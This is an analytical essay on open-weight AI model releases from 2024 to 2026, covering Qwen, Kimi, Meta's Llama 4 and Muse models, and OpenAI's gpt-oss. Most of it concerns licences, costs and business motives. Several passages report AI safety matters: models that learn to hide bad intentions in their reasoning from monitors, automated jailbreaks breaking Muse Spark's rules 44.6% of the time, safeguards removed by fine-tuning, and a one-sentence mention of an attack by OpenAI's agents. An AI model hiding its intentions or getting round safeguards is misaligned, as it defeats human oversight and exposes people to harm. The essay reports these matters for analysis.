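| June 2024 | Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 57, 72 | Apache 2.0, except the 72 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | Apache 2.0, except the 3 and the 72 |
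| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Eight sizes from 0.6 to 235 | Apache 2.0 |
| February–March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Several sizes from 0.8 to 397 | Apache 2.0 |

DeepSeek's main models need a server, but a programmer could try an idea on a laptop with a small Qwen model, then move to a larger one that worked with the same tools. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was also strong for its size. In Alibaba's tests, its base model scored 86.1 on MMLU, against 85.2 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Alibaba kept its own licence on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but the licence's limit on users mattered mainly to rivals as large as Tencent and ByteDance.

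### The models Alibaba kept for its cloud

Alibaba kept some of its largest models private. It offered Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, and Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters released that September, only through its own services. In February 2026 it published the weights of the largest Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. By July it was selling a newer flagship, Qwen3.7 Max, and appears to have kept its weights private.

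Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said the company makes its money from cloud computing, not from the open models. A business that builds on a free Qwen model still needs machines and storage, and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud service. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it needs customers to use that capacity. Keeping the Max model private gives customers who want the best Qwen a reason to buy it from Alibaba instead of a cheaper host.

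Hugging Face records which model an uploader started from, so researchers can count derivatives, the modified versions built from each model family. In October 2025 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, estimated that Qwen accounted for over 40% of new language-model derivatives each month. Llama's share had fallen from about half in late 2024 to 15%. The count depends on uploaders' labels and includes compressed copies and abandoned experiments, so it measures developers' interest better than use. Some derivatives were substantial projects. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Qwen. Some of its earlier models were built on Llama.

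### Kimi K2

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Alibaba bought about 36% of the company in 2024. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, ran on private models and became popular in China, then lost ground to DeepSeek's free app in early 2025.

On 11 July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb used for DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. That is slightly less than for V3, although K2 had about 50% more parameters. Moonshot used the MIT licence with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Unlike Alibaba and Meta, Moonshot could not refuse anyone permission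 under its licence.

Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, gave three reasons on his personal blog for publishing K2's weights. First, the company wanted a reputation, and he thought K2 would have received far less attention as a closed service. Second, outside programmers would adapt it to more machines, and some produced compressed versions within a day. Third, he thought publishing forced the team to build a better model, because outsiders who ran the weights would notice any weaknesses that Moonshot had hidden with engineering tricks in its own product. He was not speaking for the company, but his first reason suits a start-up that had just been overtaken by a rival with free weights.

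American companies also used Kimi models. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model and that DoorDash used K2.6, a later version, for simpler work. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, had used K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access the same day. It promised the weights by 27 July and published them late that night. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models, but consistently beat the other models it tested.

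K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at its release. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, choosing 16 of 896 experts. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so an input ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. To handle long inputs with less computation, K3 combines conventional layers with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the input's length. Moonshot said this and other changes gave K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2.

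At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least three of the eight-chip servers on which Meta could run Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, told Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that running K3 well took equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, said the company did not install K3 on customers' own machines because of the model's size, according to United Daily News.

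K3's size helps explain how Moonshot could afford to give it away. Few customers can run the model themselves, so most will pay somebody to host it, and Moonshot had eleven days as the only seller. API sales were already its largest source of income. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper, put the company's annual recurring revenue above $300 million in mid-June and reported that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong. Wide attention would help with sales and fundraising. But large cloud companies can afford the machines needed to run K3 and may undercut Moonshot's price. Moonshot published K3 under a new Kimi K3 licence instead of the modified MIT licence it used for K2.

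### The distillation accusation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

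Moonshot had already denied the rumour on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin told reporters that K3's gains came from its new architecture, not from copying another model. Moonshot did not answer Kratsios's more specific charges that week, but China's commerce ministry said they had no factual or legal basis. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

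Several researchers pointed out that Kratsios had published no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The timing also counts against a strong version of his claim, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and a developer cannot plan and train a model of K3's size in five weeks. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because he was attacking Moonshot at the time, calling K3 a decelerationist force on the grounds that free models reduce what companies can earn from frontier research and so weaken the incentive to do it.

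Distillation could still have played a smaller role, because Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in fine-tuning, which takes much less time. The company's defence does not rule this out, since a model with a new architecture can still be trained on another model's answers. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made the same mistake when it argued that K3's published technical details showed the charge to be amateurish.

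Anthropic had made a more detailed claim in February, that Moonshot had used fake accounts to obtain more than 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models, aimed at skills such as coding, reasoning and using tools. That is very little compared with the trillions of tokens in a training set, but over four times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. If Anthropic's figure is right, the exchanges could have improved particular skills without supplying most of K3's ability.

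The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that K3's uneven abilities might also be a sign of distillation, since a British test found its hacking skills far behind those of frontier models and its mathematics was weaker too. Moonshot may instead have trained it less on those subjects.

### The open letter and Washington's response

Companies that feared a ban on open models published a letter on 24 July urging Washington not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. The letter argued that such models help innovation and security research and let organisations run AI on their own machines. The number of signatories rose from 25 to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. OpenAI and Google joined, but Amazon and Anthropic did not. Jensen Huang also backed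 the campaign as chief executive of Nvidia, which sold the chips that people need to run such models.

Bessent wrote that the administration supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted by Hamit (2026) in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. The blacklist he had in mind restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign one. It could cut Moonshot off from American chips and cloud services, but would not by itself stop Americans from running K3. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against the use of chips abroad that Kratsios had described. Its interim rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block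 China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule covers chips and remote access to them, and does not restrict downloading foreign models.

### Why Chinese companies publish their best models

A shortage of chips is a popular explanation for Chinese open-weight releases, and K3 offers some support for it. Demand after the launch nearly exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July. A developer that cannot serve everyone loses less by letting others host its model, and it gains users it would otherwise have turned away. But it could also keep the model private and raise the price until demand fell. Alibaba has far more computing power than Moonshot and publishes many more models, so scarcity cannot be the whole reason.

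Foreign distrust of Chinese services fits the evidence better. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in 2025, yet American companies ran R1 on their own servers. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at Morningstar, said many organisations value open models because hosting them keeps sensitive data under their control, according to Antena 3's summary of a CNN report. Open weights let a Chinese developer reach customers who would never send their data to its API. Those customers may pay it nothing, but they help make its models familiar. Distrust is not universal, since Huang Zhenxin said in June that Kimi's paying users abroad had grown by 400%.

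Price competition makes it hard for a company to keep its models closed when its rivals release theirs. Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better and cheaper to use, but after DeepSeek's success Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Moonshot had also kept its main models private before K2.

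Free weights have not forced every Chinese developer to charge the same low price, however. etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, reported Goldman Sachs's estimates of what customers paid per million tokens, averaged over inputs and outputs:

| Model | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $2.30 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.18 |

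Moonshot charged the most even though it had promised to publish K3's weights. Huang Zhenxin defended the price by saying that people should not assume open or Chinese models are cheap. K3 still cost much less than Fable, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50.

The Chinese government encourages openness. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for support for open-source AI, and *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026), a state news report, quoted the industry ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models. This support gives companies a political reason to publish, and publishing lets the technology spread through Chinese industry without each firm paying for its own model. But officials have not made publication a condition of doing business, since Alibaba openly sells its Max models without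 releasing their weights. In 2024 Liang gave talent and reputation as the reasons for DeepSeek's policy, and Wong gave similar reasons for K2 a year later. Neither relied on government policy, although executives of Chinese companies would have reason to avoid presenting their models as instruments of the state.

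## Llama 4 and Meta's changes of course, 2025–2026

Meta began 2025 as the best-known publisher of open-weight models and lost that position to Chinese developers within months. In January, an anonymous post on the workplace forum Blind claimed that DeepSeek-V3 had already beaten the unfinished Llama 4 on benchmarks and that Meta's engineers were frantically dissecting it. Nobody confirmed who wrote the post. After DeepSeek released R1 later that month, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to work out how such a small company had built it. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called the loss of the open-weight lead to DeepSeek Meta's "real wake-up call".

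### The Llama 4 models

Meta published two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and previewed a third. All three could interpret images as well as text. Unlike Llama 3.1, they used a mixture-of-experts design.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Weights published |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Weights published |
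| Behemoth | About 2 trillion | 288 billion | Still in training |

Even Scout, the smaller model, was too large for most hobbyists to run. At 4 bits, its weights take up about 55 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip but not on a gaming card. Llama 3.1 had included an 8-billion-parameter model that ran on a laptop, but Llama 4 had no model that small.

Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Users disagreed within hours. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) quotes one who was "genuinely astonished how bad it is", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that the models were middling or worse on nearly every independent test. On the programming exercises of Aider, a coding tool, Maverick scored 16%, against 55% for the version of DeepSeek's V3 published two weeks earlier. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's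 generative AI work, blamed some of the poor results on hosting companies that had not finished adjusting their software. That may explain some early complaints, but the later scores did not improve much.

### The leaderboard dispute

Meta announced that Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it second in the site's ranking. Visitors to LMArena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes.

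Meta had submitted to LMArena an "experimental" version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which it disclosed in small print beside a chart, rather than the version people could download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, which voters liked. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

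*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even when the attempts are equally good. If 27 equal models each got a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest would be roughly 20 points too high.

Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions, which Al-Dahle denied. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left Meta by then after disagreements over its direction, and he had not run the Llama 4 project, but his account fits what happened on LMArena. Meta's reputation among developers depended on their trusting the models they downloaded.

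### Europe and Behemoth

Llama 4's licence kept Meta's earlier exclusion of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. It also denied people living in the European Union and companies based there the rights to multimodal models, which handle more than text, though they could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta had introduced the EU exclusion with the image-reading Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. European developers could still use the text-only Llama 3.2 models, but every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the clause excluded them from the whole family. Meta could not stop Europeans from obtaining the files, but businesses with lawyers would probably have avoided using them.

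Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Mark Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI organisation. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. *Fortune* (2025) noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and that many of Meta's researchers had already left. In July the *New York Times* reported that senior members of Wang's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta said its position on open source had not changed.

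### "Careful about what we choose to open-source"

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) compared this with his letter from a year earlier, in which he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

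Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. In 2025 he added a commercial concern. On a call with investors on the day of the letter, he said some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In 2024 he had argued that Meta gave up little by publishing because rivals would soon have something as good.

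### The closed Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. At first the model ran in Meta's own products, and selected users had access through an API. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, among the top five models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13. Wang said the company planned to open-source future versions.

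Two months later, Wang gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he said the model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. He also said a company can reduce such risks in its own product in ways that are much harder to apply to an open model.

Under its safety framework, Meta can release a model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards because, after testing its scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, the company could not rule out that the model could materially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent abusers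 and monitor suspicious users over time. With these safeguards, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of one set of dangerous biological requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

Meta had a real reason to keep the model closed, since detection and monitoring work only while it stays on Meta's servers. But test results in the same report weaken that reason. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the difficult steps in creating and using such weapons. Muse Spark led the best open model on chemical threats by 66.7 to 53.3, trailed it on biological threats by 50.0 to 56.3, and tied with it on carrying out an operation. Publishing Muse Spark would therefore have added little marginal risk in biology, the subject Wang singled out, unless the model had strengths that these tests missed.

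### Why Meta closed its best model

Safety can only be part of the explanation, because Zuckerberg gave his warning in July 2025, months before Meta had this model to test. Meta also had commercial reasons. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described a plan to release closed models first, to manage safety risks and protect their specifications, and open versions later.

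Llama 4's poor reception explains why Zuckerberg replaced the team better than it explains the closed release of Muse Spark, since a company gains little by keeping a weak model closed. Muse Spark was the first Meta model in a year that customers might pay for, and in July Meta offered version 1.1 to outside developers through an API. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness had relied on the fact that selling access to models was not Meta's business model.

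Rising costs made paying customers more attractive to Meta. It expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner) describes a turn towards models Meta could keep private and charge for. Most of the spending would have been necessary even if Meta had published all its models, since it also needs data centres for its own products, but investors wanted a return on it.

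The new leadership probably affected the timing more than the direction. Wang's group discussed closed models within weeks of his arrival, but Zuckerberg had chosen him and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. The commercial motive seems the strongest because it explains why Meta closed the model it could sell. The safety results gave Meta another reason, which was easier to defend in public.

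### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark that carries out tasks on a user's own computer. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which it had never used for a Llama model. Quantized to 4 bits, the weights take up about 15 GB, so Glimmer fits on a good gaming graphics card. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) connected the return to open weights with the Chinese lead, rising AI bills, and recent security incidents. Hugging Face had just used a Chinese open-weight model to respond to an attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted such work.

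The same day, Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He mainly argues that safety depends on a balance of power. People want different things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some of them over others, however well its makers trained it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even weak cases, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, if only one attacker had a superintelligent hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, it would help people repair their systems.

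Zuckerberg's argument supports wide access to AI more than it supports open weights. A free chat app, which he plans to offer, would also give everyone a lawyer. To justify publishing weights, he needs the further claim that people should not depend on a company's permission, which he makes only briefly. He also repeats his 2024 argument that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and adds that they will sometimes have better models. But defenders can keep that lead in models only if someone withholds the better ones from the public.

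He is more tentative about biological weapons. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials instead of knowledge, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if examples of harm began to appear, though that change would come too late for weights already published.

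Zuckerberg said the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He seems to have meant models that no outsider can use at all, so selling access to a closed model does not strictly contradict him.

Zuckerberg asked Washington not to restrict foreign open models and to defend distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has long tried to break Meta's business model, reluctantly agreed with him about open source and centralised power. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* doubted that Meta could or would deliver what he described, and Fortune (2026) reported that critics found the essay fantastical.

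### Independent directors and release criteria

Zuckerberg also wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do the same.

This gives the board a way to object to a dangerous release, a check that the heads of most AI companies do not face. But as Zuckerberg himself mentioned, Meta is founder-controlled, so directors who blocked him could lose their seats. Though the directors can find a model too dangerous to publish, the plan does not let them require Meta to publish a safe one, so it does not make the commitment to openness any firmer.

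### Muse Spark Open

On 12 October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed models that it presented as rivals to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

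Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta worked with Apple so that it could run on two linked Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. At 8 bits, the weights take up 816 GB, which fits in the combined terabyte, and the machines must read 42 GB for each token. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, so if the two work in turn, they can generate at most about 28 tokens a second. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would manage fewer than two. A pair of these machines is expensive for one person, though cheap compared with a server.

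Meta published fewer safety findings with this release than it had for the closed model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training, "strong safeguards" in every risk category measured, and compliance with the thresholds in Meta's framework. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it said would come soon.

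The missing report matters because Meta could not reuse its reasons for judging the closed model acceptable. It had lowered that model's risk partly by monitoring users, which it cannot do once people download a model. Meta now relies mainly on refusal training, which users can remove by fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, automated attackers that adapted over several messages had gotten the original Muse Spark to break its content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The most useful evidence would be a test in which experts remove the new safeguards and measure how much the model helps with a weapon, but Meta's announcement does not mention one. The model card recommends that anyone who deploys the model add their own guardrails, but this does not protect against attackers who run the model themselves.

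Meta also wrote a new licence. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, summarises the terms:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it deploys the model in products.
- Users must follow an acceptable-use policy.
- The same conditions cover modified versions and the model's outputs.

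The revenue limit is far stricter than Llama's limit of 700 million users. Many ordinary firms have sales of $240 million a year, which is enough to reach the limit of $20 million a month, though the licence still lets them use the model internally. Lambert thinks the condition on outputs leaves developers unsure whether they can safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's text, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

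### How developers and the press reacted

Lambert, who follows open models closely, called it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He ranked it above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He estimated that it and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. He also expected it to find users, because in his data Western open models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and ability.

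Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, since it scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had already released. Lambert thought it more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the extra training lowered the score by only one point on the Artificial Analysis index. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* noted that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents.

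### How firm Meta's commitment was

| Date | Model | Was it Meta's best available model? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Download, Llama licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | Download, Llama licence, with no rights for EU developers |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Yes | Meta's products, with an API for outside developers from July |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | No | Download, Apache 2.0 |
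| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Yes | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | No | Download, Muse licence |

The best argument that Meta has been consistent starts with its aims. In *Sam vs. Zuck on the Geopolitics of AI*, Chavez explained in 2024 that Meta mainly used AI in its own products and did not want to depend on a supplier strong enough to threaten its advertising business. Popular open models serve that aim even if they are not Meta's best. Zuckerberg had said before Llama 3.1 that he might hold something back, and Meta had delayed one size of Llama 2 for further testing. Meta also returned to open weights when it could have stayed closed, as Anthropic has, and the model it published in October was far more capable than any Llama.

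The case for calling Meta opportunistic is that its policy followed its market position. Meta gave away its best model when it wasn't in the business of selling access. It kept its first model good enough to sell closed, and opened a version of it only after a better one had replaced it and Chinese developers had won over the programmers who once built on Llama. Zuckerberg's reasons also changed, although publishing itself had not. In 2024 he argued that it did Meta little harm, and in 2025 that it might mainly help competitors.

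The first reading explains why Meta opens any models at all, but the second better predicts which ones, and Wang has more or less adopted it as policy. Developers who build on a Meta model can therefore rely on the files they have already downloaded, but not on getting the next version or keeping the same terms. The licence went from Apache 2.0 to a $20 million revenue limit in nine weeks. Publishing a model while still selling it as its best would be stronger evidence of Meta's commitment, but Meta has not yet done this.

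## OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025

On 31 January 2025, four days after the market shock over DeepSeek, Sam Altman took questions from Reddit users. When one asked about releasing model weights, he replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". The phrase made headlines, including Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). But in his full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he also said that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

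DeepSeek was probably not the only reason he changed his mind. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that businesses increasingly wanted models they could inspect and adapt. The insiders also thought OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

### The promise and the two delays

On 31 March Altman promised that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed it, saying the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He never explained what it was, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

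The press then expected the model in mid-July. On 11 July Altman postponed it again, without a new date, because OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, one of the company's research leaders, said the model was phenomenal but the bar for publishing weights was high. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model the way it retires models on its own servers.

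Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the same day, and Phillips presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers (*OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). That may also have been true, but OpenAI later published safety work that fits the reason Altman gave. The first delay is harder to assess because he gave almost no reason for it.

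### Two models that fit on one chip

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy. Both are text-only mixture-of-experts models.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 128, of which 4 are used | 32, of which 4 are used |
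| Size of the weights | 65 GB | 14 GB |
| Memory needed to run it | 80 GB, one data-centre GPU | 16 GB, a good laptop |

At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up about 234 GB. OpenAI stored the experts' weights, over 90% of the total, at an average of 4.25 bits each. Quantizing a model after training, the usual practice, makes it somewhat less accurate. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the weights already quantized, so the model learned to work at low precision.

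Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, this would cost about $4.2 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3. Like DeepSeek's figure, this estimate leaves out research, salaries and failed experiments. OpenAI described the training data only as trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with a focus on science, mathematics and programming.

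Users can set the models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, with longer and more expensive answers at each step.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) said the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, matched or beat o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company was then selling, on programming contests, general knowledge and tool use. The model card was more cautious, saying gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini's accuracy. On a test of realistic health conversations, the model did nearly as well as o3, OpenAI's stronger reasoning model. It was weaker on a version of MMLU translated into 14 languages, averaging 81.3% against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. In Yoruba it scored 62.4% to o3's 78.0%. These results fit poorly with one of OpenAI's reasons for the release, helping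 people in emerging markets.

OpenAI did not publish general benchmark comparisons with Chinese open models. It told reporters it would leave those to others (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). DeepSeek reported R1's results on several of the same tests, which allows a rough comparison, though each company tested its own model.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |
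|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition maths) | 95.8 | 92.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Aider (editing code) | 44.4 | 34.2 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 16.8 | 6.7 | 30.1 |

The smaller gpt-oss model matched R1 on science questions with about one thirty-second as many parameters. Both gpt-oss models were much worse than R1 at recalling facts and editing code. By August, R1 was more than six months old, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all since published stronger models.

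*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside comparison with six other open models, placed both gpt-oss models in the middle of the field. They did well in programming and poorly in languages other than English, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes beat the larger gpt-oss-120b. That last finding deserves some caution, since the paper gives the wrong number of active experts for gpt-oss-120b. Early tests may also have understated the models' ability, because OpenAI had trained them on a new conversation format that several hosting companies reportedly set up incorrectly.

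### What OpenAI gave away

Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". He thought most people would prefer a service like ChatGPT, but that they should be able to control and modify their own AI when they needed to, and he mentioned privacy. He also wanted the world to build on American open models "based on democratic values". This fit the Trump administration's AI plan, which had called for leading American open models two weeks earlier.

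The company also gave a research reason, saying it hoped outsiders would build systems that watch the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Users could read that reasoning in full, unlike o1's. OpenAI had avoided training the models to make it look acceptable, because a model trained that way can learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. As a result, the reasoning could contain false or offensive text, and OpenAI told developers not to show it directly to their users.

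Critics thought OpenAI gave up very little with the release. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said before the launch that the company had used only publicly known components so it could publish a useful model without revealing how it built its best ones. Aleksa Gordić, a former Google DeepMind researcher, agreed about the motive but did not object to it. He told Goldman it was the best a company could do if it wanted to help the public and protect its business. Goldman added that OpenAI had not described how the model chooses its experts, but the model card does. OpenAI did not release its training data and methods, which held the more valuable secrets.

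A harsher version of the criticism is that OpenAI gave away only what no longer earned it money. The timing partly supports this, because OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later and o4-mini stopped being one of its leading products. But programmers were still paying for o4-mini through the API on the day of the release, and any cloud company could now host a comparable model. Amazon could offer its customers an OpenAI model for the first time. OpenAI therefore risked losing some revenue from cheap API access. It risked far less of its ChatGPT revenue, because few of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would set up a text-only model themselves.

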